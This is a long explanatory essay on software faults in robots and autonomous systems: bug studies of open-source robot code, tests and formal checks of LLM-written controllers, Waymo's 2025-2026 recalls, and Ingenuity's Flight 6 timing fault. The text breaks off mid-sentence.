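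Reproducing a known bug is also much easier than discovering an unknown one. After the European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016, investigators reproduced the crash in simulation, but by then they knew which circumstances to simulate. The 2018 researchers had a similar advantage, because they could read the fix before they looked for the bug.

An automatic test also needs a rule for telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. It is easy to check that the warehouse cart stops within five centimetres of the mark, but harder to check that it keeps a sensible distance from people, because that distance depends on where the people are going and what the cart is carrying. Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues found that 115 bugs in ROBUST had effects an onlooker could see, and that detecting them relied heavily on a person noticing something wrong. Developers seldom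 wrote an automatic test even after a bug had surfaced. Only 15 of 156 repairs to bugs that occurred at start-up or while the robot was running included a test.

Simulators can also be wrong. Liao and colleagues counted 40 symptoms in which a simulation broke the laws of physics or the robot's own mechanics, and simulation was the largest source of bugs among the functions specific to AI-driven robots. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the cart can pass every braking test in simulation and then slide into the real shelf. Testing on real machines is therefore still necessary, but simulation remains useful because it can reveal bugs that don't depend on the floor, such as a missing "break", before anyone is standing next to the propeller.

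It is less certain how far the 2018 result applies beyond one autopilot, ArduPilot. As evidence that it applies more widely, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues cite a study of onboard software from 14 NASA missions, which found that 61% of 520 faults did not depend on complex conditions. They also cite a study of 33 navigation bugs in academic robots, in which a crude simulation was enough to reproduce many of the bugs. But they warn that ArduPilot has a fairly simple control loop, and that more complex systems may have bugs that are harder to simulate. The map-deleting bug in the ROS navigation software is one of these harder bugs, because it depends on two messages arriving together.

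### What the records leave out

All these samples come from open-source projects. Liao and colleagues had to exclude Tesla's Optimus because its code is closed, and most makers of factory robots and driverless trucks do not publish their control code either. Those companies may test more thoroughly than volunteer projects do, or they may have fewer outsiders looking for mistakes, but public records are not enough to determine which is true.

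The way researchers choose bugs also favours some kinds over others. Chen and colleagues discarded bugs without a clear description or an available repair, which would likely exclude a fault that makes a robot swerve once a month for no apparent reason. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate their sample partly because they are easy to report and fix. They reply that ArduPilot would be unlikely to be so popular if its developers had left the most disruptive bugs in place. That is a fair point about bugs that disrupt ordinary use, but a product can stay popular for years despite a rare and dangerous bug.

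These studies mostly leave out wrong specifications. To decide what counted as a bug, the ROBUST researchers asked whether the problem resulted from a deliberate design decision or a mistake. The settings change that preceded the 2019 pallet accident would not appear in such a collection, because it was made at one plant and did not alter any public code. Because the studies collect mainly coding errors, they cannot test Leveson's claim that flawed requirements cause nearly all serious software accidents.

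Percentages from one sample are a poor guide to those in another. Software crashes make up 31% of the known effects in Chen and colleagues' sample and about 20% of the identified symptoms in Liao and colleagues' sample, but under 3% of the ArduPilot bugs. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between a single autopilot and a robot assembled from many separate nodes, but some surely comes from how each team searched for and classified bugs.

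These figures don't measure the risk of injury, because a collection counts each bug once, no matter how often it causes a failure. A bug that makes a gripper twitch every day in a thousand laboratories counts the same as one that makes a drone fall once in a hundred thousand flights. To estimate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many robots ran the faulty version, for how many hours, and how often people were within reach. A bug that swings an arm the wrong way hurts nobody if the arm is behind a locked fence, but it might break someone's wrist if the robot works in a hospital.

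The samples are also getting old. ROBUST covers 2010 to 2018 and the ArduPilot collection ends in 2017, so people wrote almost all of that code. Code that language models write may contain a different mix of errors.

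## Robot control code written by language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text, including computer code, that can write working programs from a description in plain English. Someone could ask it for a controller that parks the warehouse cart one metre short of a shelf. That controller may contain the same bugs as human-written robot software, and it may also rely on guesses about the cart. Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, point out that people's instructions often omit the robot's dynamics, units, timing and exact command format. The LLM then fills the gaps with assumptions that may be false for that robot.

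### Writing a program or choosing each movement

In the simplest arrangement, a language model writes the controller once, and the robot then runs on that code alone. A language model can also rewrite the code after each trial, using a record of what went wrong. In both cases, the controller is an ordinary program that people can read and test before the robot runs it.

An LLM can also control the robot live, choosing each movement from a camera image. This leaves no finished program to inspect, and the LLM is often too slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a series of tests at the AI company Anthropic, estimates that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. An LLM working without lengthy reasoning produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A cart rolling at 1 metre per second would cover 2.5 to 5 metres between commands.

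Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the LLM worked, so their results are a best case. Even so, LLMs that moved a simulated arm directly completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. Several did better by writing Python code, which kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, almost the full length of the test. No LLM got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Results improved when the LLM only gave general commands, such as a walking speed, to a policy that others had already trained to move the legs.

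Newer models can do more. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), LLMs controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each LLM practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

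Performance varied a lot between the ten tasks. Astra made no mistakes on the toy piano, the abacus or a job fitting parts at a conveyor, and every LLM walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no LLM got any laundry into the washing machine. The success rate is a poor measure of safety, because a failed episode could mean that the robot stood still or fell onto the table.

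### Repairing code until it passes a set of tests

Tripathi and colleagues use tests to find the wrong guesses. One LLM writes a navigation controller, and a test suite checks it at three levels. The first tests check the code itself, for instance for banned libraries. The next tests check its parts separately, for instance whether every point on a planned path lies in free space. The last tests run the whole controller in simulation, where it must reach the goal without a collision.

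If a test fails, a second LLM reads the error report and edits the code once. If the edited version fails too, the second LLM adds rules to the original instructions, and the first LLM writes a new controller. This repeats until every test passes or 20 rounds have run.

In one run with GPT-5.2, the robot started 222 pixels from the goal and got within 103. After the first edit, it got no closer than 200. The second LLM added rules, including one to stop and turn when an obstacle was close ahead and another to try an "unstick" manoeuvre after 25 steps without progress. The next controller passed after one more edit.

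Five LLMs each wrote robot controllers in five runs on a flat map. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never produced a working controller on the first attempt, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in two runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three. With repairs, every run succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 needed at most 5 rounds of repair, and GPT-4o needed up to 15. In Webots, a simulator with realistic physics, Opus 4.5 needed at most 2 rounds and GPT-4.1 up to 9. These models are about a year old or older, so current ones would probably need fewer repairs.

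The researchers tested each controller in Webots in the same arena where they had repaired it, and none of the obstacles moved. Passing is therefore weak evidence of how a controller would behave in a different arena, and even weaker evidence for a warehouse with people in it. The tests also depend on what the people who write them remember to include, and people make mistakes with units too. Tripathi and colleagues give their robot's starting heading as 40 radians, which is more than six full turns, so they probably mean 40 degrees.

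An LLM can also make mistakes when judging the results. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A conventional checker that encodes the rules of the task would have rejected all 45. GPT-4 is an old model, but Samani and Atkeson warn that LLMs with similar training can make similar errors, so one may approve another's mistake.

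### Rewriting the controller after each failure

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) gives an LLM images of a robot's failed attempt. A simulated robot arm attempts a task while the system saves camera images and a log, which includes how close the gripper came to the object. The LLM identifies the main failure, decides whether the vision code, the control logic or a parameter caused it, and picks the one change that would help most. It then writes a complete new controller.

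This loop has several safeguards. The system first compiles the new code in isolation. If the code doesn't compile, lacks a required function or crashes on start-up, the arm goes back to the last working controller. During the trial, the system limits every command to a maximum size and sends a command of zero if the code raises an error.

These safeguards do not catch code that runs without errors but moves the arm the wrong way. A limit on each command also does not limit the total movement. If each command can move the arm by 1 centimetre and the controller sends 20 a second, the arm can travel 20 centimetres in the wrong direction within a second. A zero command leaves the arm still in Kumar's tests, but in Berman and colleagues' simulation, a humanoid collapsed when it received zero commands.

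Kumar used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on three tasks:

| Task | LLM calls or versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 3 calls | 4 of 4 repeats |
| Put a drinks can in a bin | 2 calls | 20 of 20 repeats |
| Stack one cube on another | 20 versions | 91% |

Kumar reports the first two results as 100% based on four repeats, but a controller that works 70% of the time would succeed all four times in about a quarter of such tests.

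In the stacking task, the code for converting points in the camera image into positions in space used a minus sign that is correct for a common vision library but wrong for this simulator. This error and a second mix-up of conventions put the estimated positions off by 5 to 8 centimetres, when stacking allowed an error of about 2. The LLM adjusted the arm's movements through six versions, without a single success, before it identified the vision code as a possible cause. Correcting the sign raised the success rate to 33%, and further corrections to the vision code raised it to 70%.

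Most people would find it hard to spot that sign error by watching the arm, so this is good evidence that an LLM can debug robot code. But in the remaining 9% of stacking attempts, the gripper's fingers knocked the lower cube, and the LLM identified the cause but didn't find a way to avoid it. The choice of model also matters, since OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3 failed all three tasks within the same number of attempts when Kumar used it in place of Claude Code.

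### Checking the instruction before writing any code

Even correct code is dangerous if it carries out a dangerous instruction. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks each instruction before a robot acts on it. SafeGate takes its hazard types from ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard on machine risk.

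Suppose someone tells a home robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter. An LLM first lists hazards that come from the task, the surroundings and the person, along with important facts it doesn't have, such as the daughter's age. The system then matches each hazard to a template that a person has written. Fixed rules make the decision:

- If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, SafeGate refuses.
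- If a critical fact is missing, it asks the user.
- If no template covers a hazard, it waits until someone adds one.
- Otherwise, it authorises the task.

For an authorised task, the templates set conditions for the robot. In the coffee example, they might require the robot to stay at least half a metre from small children, to have a lid on the cup before it sets off, and to stop if the cup tips. A planner lists the robot's intended actions, and SafeGate works out the state after each one. The solver Z3, which checks whether logical formulas can all be true together, helps verify that the plan meets every condition. A monitor repeats the checks while the robot moves and halts it at the first violation.

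On a benchmark of 230 instructions, SafeGate blocked or questioned all 100 unsafe ones and authorised 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, which judged the same instructions in a single step, also authorised none of the unsafe ones, but only 43 of the safe ones. Two earlier systems with fixed constraints authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe instructions. Because the benchmark has only 100 unsafe instructions, a system that authorised none of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate requested clarification for 28% of the ambiguous instructions, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

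These figures cover only the steps up to the decision, so they don't measure how well the solver or the monitor works. Obi and colleagues tested those parts on a real robot but describe the outcome without numbers. If the LLM overlooks a hazard in the first step, the plan can pass every check and still hurt someone.

### What a proof covers and what a random test covers

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes using Z3 on generated code in much more detail. The controllers run a simulated steel mill, which squeezes a hot slab to a target thickness in several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers and revised them based on their results in simulation, and the researchers audited 174 of them.

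To prove a property with Z3, the audit translates the code into formulas and adds a formula for the opposite of the property. Z3 then searches for an input that makes all the formulas true. For example, suppose the warehouse cart's code sets its speed to the smaller of 2 and half the distance to the shelf. Z3 would look for a distance that gives a speed above 2 and establish that none exists, so the property holds for every allowed input, including those nobody would think to test.

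Z3 proved that none of the 174 controllers ever rolls a slab thinner than the target, exceeds the mill's limit for one pass or chooses a negative reduction. These proofs are weaker than they sound because they assume that each controller chooses from the simulator's list of permitted reductions, which already excludes any that would break these rules. Random tests check whether a controller keeps to the list, and the simulator enforces it anyway, much as a safety filter would.

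The audit also checked whether a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction as a thinner one. Z3 could not prove or disprove this for any of the controllers, because the translator cannot handle the code that reads the list. The audit instead ran each controller on 207 inputs, 200 random and 7 chosen by hand, and thirteen controllers failed. The controller with the best simulated results passed, although it breaks the rule on inputs that were not tested. With a target of 5 mm, it takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm off a 7.05 mm slab.

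The cause is a finishing rule in the code: if the list allows it, take off everything that remains. The list goes up in steps of 0.1 mm. At 7.00 mm, exactly 2.0 mm remains and the list allows 2.0, so the rule applies. At 7.05 mm, 2.05 mm remains but the list still stops at 2.0, so the code falls back on a rule for earlier passes:

reduction = thickness × (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 7.05 × 0.095 ≈ 0.7 mm

As the code is written, the finishing rule applies only when the remaining steel is an exact number of tenths of a millimetre. A random thickness almost never is, so the random tests would nearly always have compared the second rule with itself, and that rule does take more off thicker slabs. In general, if a property fails for a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

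(1 − p)^n

With 200 random tests, an error that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected 13% of the time, and one that affects 0.1% goes undetected 82%. Random tests therefore usually find common errors but often miss narrow ones like this.

The same gap between the two rules can stop production. In one simulated job, the slab had to go from 5.400015 mm to 2 mm, but the list allowed a reduction of only 3.4 mm. The excess of 0.000015 mm kept the finishing rule from applying, so the controller chose a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated its choice until the job timed out. The controller never broke a safety rule, and none of the audit's 11 properties required it to make progress.

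An earlier version of the audit "proved" the false property about thicker slabs. The translator could not handle the line that sets the reduction, so it kept an older value of zero. A reduction that is always zero never gets smaller as the slab gets thicker. Z3's proof was therefore valid for the formulas it received, but those formulas did not describe the code. This kind of mistake produced proofs for 63 controllers before the researchers corrected it.

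The audit also doesn't check the forces that a controller's choices produce. In 81 simulated jobs, the best generated controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while a simple handwritten one did so 4 times. The generated controller was much better at reaching the target temperature, so it scored higher overall.

### Faster repairs and the evidence from real robots

The main advantage of generated code is how quickly mistakes can be found and repaired. Siboni and colleagues' audit typically takes 0.05 seconds per controller, and their longest searches completed 30 rounds of writing and testing in 36 to 73 minutes. Few engineering teams could revise a controller thirty times in an hour. But fast revision can't reveal facts that both the instructions and the simulator leave out, such as the weight of the cart's load.

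Anthropic has compared LLMs with people at programming a real robot. In August 2025, teams of its employees, who were not robotics experts, programmed a robot dog to do various tasks. One team was almost rammed by a runaway robot dog. According to *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 later worked alone on the tasks that people had completed and was about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

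Most other recent hardware results come from LLMs that choose movements live. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Working from camera images, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by other models.

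These are large gains, but they do not remove the delay between commands. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra pausing for seconds before each movement. The roboticist Zeyu Shen told Williams that the model reacts too slowly to sudden changes. A robot that depends on a remote LLM also needs an onboard backup for when the internet connection fails.

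There is much less evidence from real robots for the methods that check generated code. Tripathi and colleagues, Kumar, and Siboni and colleagues worked only in simulation, and Obi and colleagues give no figures for their real robot. None measured how often a controller that passed its checks later hit a person or damaged a machine. For now, a robot running generated code near people needs the same separate emergency stop and speed limit as any other robot.

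## Waymo's software recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed at least five recalls for faults in its driving software. In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a vehicle has a safety defect and commits to remedying it. A recall does not necessarily take the cars off the road, as Waymo pointed out after an early version of ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that it did.

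### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

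In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to a combination of two parts of its software. One was an older feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users will do, which came with a release dated 20 August and reached much of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

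The fault looks more like a wrong specification than a coding error. After the remedy, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The old ranking had probably been wrong for a long time, but it did no harm until the new predictions triggered it. Testing the ranking or the predictions alone could easily have missed the problem. If Waymo's written requirements already put the school bus first, though, the fault was a coding error. Waymo has not published those requirements, and it left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

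Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November they installed an update on all affected cars. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair.

### Incidents after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to The Robot Report. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) dates all 19 to after the update, which conflicts with the district's letter. In a complaint quoted by Government Technology, the district said one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Texas authorities asked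 Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A car can also pass a school bus for a reason the November update did not address. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. Its software prompted Waymo's remote assistance staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Nobody crashed. The new ranking of priorities may have worked as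 intended, since the car stayed stopped until the agent gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had chosen a design in which one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to investigate whether Waymo's software update was an adequate remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not yet a finding against Waymo. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

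Without the total, it is hard to tell how much the update helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks before 17 November 2025, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update. If only a bare majority did, the weekly rate fell by about three quarters. But if the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, the later ones all happened within about 15 school weeks, and a bare majority would mean that the rate over those weeks was only 40% lower. In both cases, the fall per mile would be larger if the fleet was driving more. A complete repair would have left no incidents from the original cause, but the public record does not separate such incidents from cases like the wrong answer in January.

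### Entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and decided on a recall in June.

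In the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Giving other hazards too much weight is a wrong specification, which might, for example, lead a car to move between two cones to keep its distance from a truck. Failing to recognise the zone is closer to a missing capability, though probably only a partial one, because the cars must have recognised many other construction zones. Since Waymo writes "and/or", outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies to which car. They also cannot rule out a coding error behind either. Road works are a normal part of freeway driving, so Waymo had good reason to prepare for them.

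Waymo updated the cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, but within days three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

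California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November.

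One of these recalls covers the closed lanes. It has no final remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. The other covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. Perhaps the software did not keep the instruction in its estimate of the state once the officer was out of view. The short public account fits either a missing capability or a bug in code that was supposed to remember the instruction.

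Waymo had used a driving restriction as a stopgap before. In April 2026 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by excluding more places and times with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a final remedy. Such a restriction narrows the conditions the car is designed to drive in but doesn't give it a new ability. It works even if the software cannot recognise the hazard, but someone has to know where the hazard is likely to be.

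### Which filing each vehicle count belongs to

Press reports give different vehicle counts partly because they mix up the filings.

| Filing | Date | Vehicles | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |
| Recall 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads |
| Recall 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones |
| Query RQ26006 | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 | Whether the school bus remedy worked |
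| Recall 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes |

At least one report gave the June figure of 3,871 for the November recalls. Rivers (2026) gives the figure of 4,488 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and writes that the recall on manual traffic control appears to cover the same cars. The school bus query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, possibly because Waymo has retired some of the recalled vehicles.

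### One update for every car

Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it can update them without asking customers to take them to a garage. It installed the school bus update on 3,067 cars in 12 days. A taxi company would have to retrain each of its human drivers to correct a dangerous habit, and some would return to the habit.

An update can spread a fault just as quickly. Waymo's cars drove on in front of school buses in this way only after the August release, and a month later much of the fleet had the fault. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, probably also because they shared the same program. Human drivers copy each other's mistakes too, but one driver's bad habit does not spread to thousands of others within weeks.

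If an update introduces a fault that shows up once every 100,000 miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving a total of two million miles a week would show it 20 times a week. A single car, covering about 670 miles a week, would show it about once in three years. The fault would put more people at risk in the fleet, but engineers would also have far more chances to notice it.

Companies can limit the damage by installing an update on a few cars first. With 5% of this fleet updated, the fault would appear once a week on average, but a given week would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of passing without it. Faults near school buses are harder to catch because cars meet stopped buses only at certain hours on school days. An urgent repair can also introduce new faults. Waymo's school bus update included other changes to how the cars behave around buses, and each change needed testing too.

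### How many encounters it takes to trust a fix

Let p be the updated software's failure rate per encounter with a stopped school bus. As with the random tests of generated code, the chance of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, an engineer can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

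Waymo has not published how often its cars failed before the update. If they wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, then 300 encounters without a failure after the update would be almost no evidence of improvement, because the old software would have had a 74% chance of doing the same. It takes 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the rate has fallen at all, and 30,000 to show that it has fallen to a tenth. If a single failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, and it takes about 47,000 encounters to show a fall to a tenth.

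If the fleet met 500 stopped school buses each school day, it would take six days to reach 3,000 encounters and twelve school weeks to reach 30,000. On 5 December 2025, about ten school days after finishing the update, Waymo said it believed its updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). At that rate, the fleet would have had about 5,000 encounters by then. If there were no failures among them, that would have been enough to support Waymo's claim, but not a claim that the problem was nearly gone.

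The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Citations undercount violations, because a police officer or a camera on the bus has to record each one. If only one violation in four leads to a citation, a record of no citations in n encounters gives a bound of 12/n instead of 3/n. Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many buses the cars met and how many violations went uncited.

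The encounters must also resemble future ones, which is a problem for road works because their layout keeps changing. The incidents in the November freeway recall began in October, three months after the cars had returned to freeways. Even if the cars had handled 1,000 closures correctly over the summer, the bound on the failure rate would have been 0.3%, or up to three expected failures in the next 1,000. It takes far less evidence to show that a fix has failed. The three cars that entered closed lanes days after the 6 November update were enough to show that it had not solved the problem.

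### Waymo's safety record and the regulators' concerns

Waymo describes its November recalls as voluntary and as standard steps in refining its technology, and it reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. "Voluntary" means that NHTSA did not order the recalls. The agency did apply some pressure in the school bus case, when Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall.

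Waymo also points to its overall record. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 170 million miles, with 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). A more recent Waymo figure, which Rivers mentions, is 95% fewer serious crashes. Given that record, taking every car off the road could cause more injuries if passengers drove themselves instead.

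But a low average crash rate can hide a rare, dangerous situation. Suppose closed freeway lanes make up one mile in 100,000. Even if driving there were a thousand times as dangerous as usual, the overall crash rate would rise by only 1%, while people working in those lanes would face the full risk. The lack of collisions doesn't prove much either, because there were only eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn. The approximation 3/n is too rough for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 24%, so the record is compatible with a collision in nearly one incident out of four. California's DMV based its ban on this specific risk and called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

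According to Wilson, Waymo also argues that recall procedures do not suit software that improves continually. It has a point, since owners have nothing to do when a notice is filed three weeks after a repair, and Waymo was the only owner here. But the school bus filing put a description of the fault and the repair's completion date on the public record. NHTSA is now using that date, 17 November 2025, to separate incidents before the remedy from those after it.

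## The Mars helicopter Ingenuity: a timestamp error and a crash over featureless sand

Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms, flew on Mars from April 2021 to January 2024. NASA's engineers could not retrieve it for inspection, as engineers can when a Waymo car drives into a closed lane. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed it for up to five test flights in 30 days, and it made 72. On Flight 6, a data-handling fault made it swing wildly, but it landed safely. On Flight 72, the navigation software had too few features on the ground to track, and the helicopter crashed.

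### How Ingenuity estimated its motion

Nobody on Earth could steer Ingenuity in real time because a radio signal took more than 15 minutes to reach Mars at the time of its first flight, according to Inside Unmanned Systems (2021). The team uploaded a list of waypoints before each flight, and the helicopter flew between them on its own. Mars has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field for a compass, so Ingenuity had to work out its motion from its own sensors.

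The most important of these sensors measured the helicopter's acceleration and rotation. Software can add up the accelerations to get a speed, and add up the speeds to get a position. Engineers call this dead reckoning, and its weakness is that the errors add up too. Suppose the software's estimate of which way is down is wrong by one degree. It then mistakes a little of Mars's gravity (3.7 m/s²) for a sideways acceleration of

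3.7 × sin 1° ≈ 0.065 m/s²

After ten seconds, the estimated speed is off by 0.65 metres per second and the position by about 3 metres. After a minute, the errors are 3.9 metres per second and 117 metres.

A downward-facing camera kept these errors small by taking 30 pictures a second. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, describes the procedure in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. For each picture, the software first read the timestamp to establish when the camera had taken it. It then predicted where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with where they did appear. For example, if a rock should have moved back 2 metres in half a second but had moved 2.1, the helicopter was probably flying at 4.2 metres per second instead of 4. The software corrected its estimate by a fraction K of the difference:

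new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

This is the basic step of a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements. K is close to 1 when the measurement's assumed error is much smaller than that of the filter's prediction, and close to 0 when it is much larger.

The software compared each picture with a recent reference picture, called a base frame. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025), it chose a new base frame when too few features still matched, when the matching features were badly spread over the picture, or when the old base frame had been used for too many comparisons. To convert a shift in the picture into metres, the software used the helicopter's height, measured by a laser altimeter, and assumed that all the features lay on a plane with a known slope.

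Ingenuity did not compare its pictures with a map, so errors in its horizontal position and heading still grew slowly. Its tilt estimate also drifted. In tests of the method on Earth, the estimate was off by about 1.5 degrees after 120 seconds, according to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024).

The controller used these estimates to adjust the rotors 500 times a second. It could not pause when an estimate looked doubtful, because the helicopter was unstable, like the balanced stick that Stein analysed. An engineer at AeroVironment, which built the airframe, told Inside Unmanned Systems that the helicopter could not fly for even half a second without such corrections.

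### Flight 6: correcting errors that did not exist

On 22 May 2021, Ingenuity was supposed to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, take pictures along a 15-metre leg to the south, then fly 50 metres northeast and land. About 54 seconds into the flight, near the end of the first leg, a glitch in the delivery of camera pictures caused one to be lost. From then on, every picture reached the navigation software intact but with the wrong timestamp.

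Grip does not give the size of the timing error, but a simple illustration shows why even a small one matters. At 30 pictures a second, being one picture out means being wrong by a thirtieth of a second. At 4 metres per second, the helicopter covers

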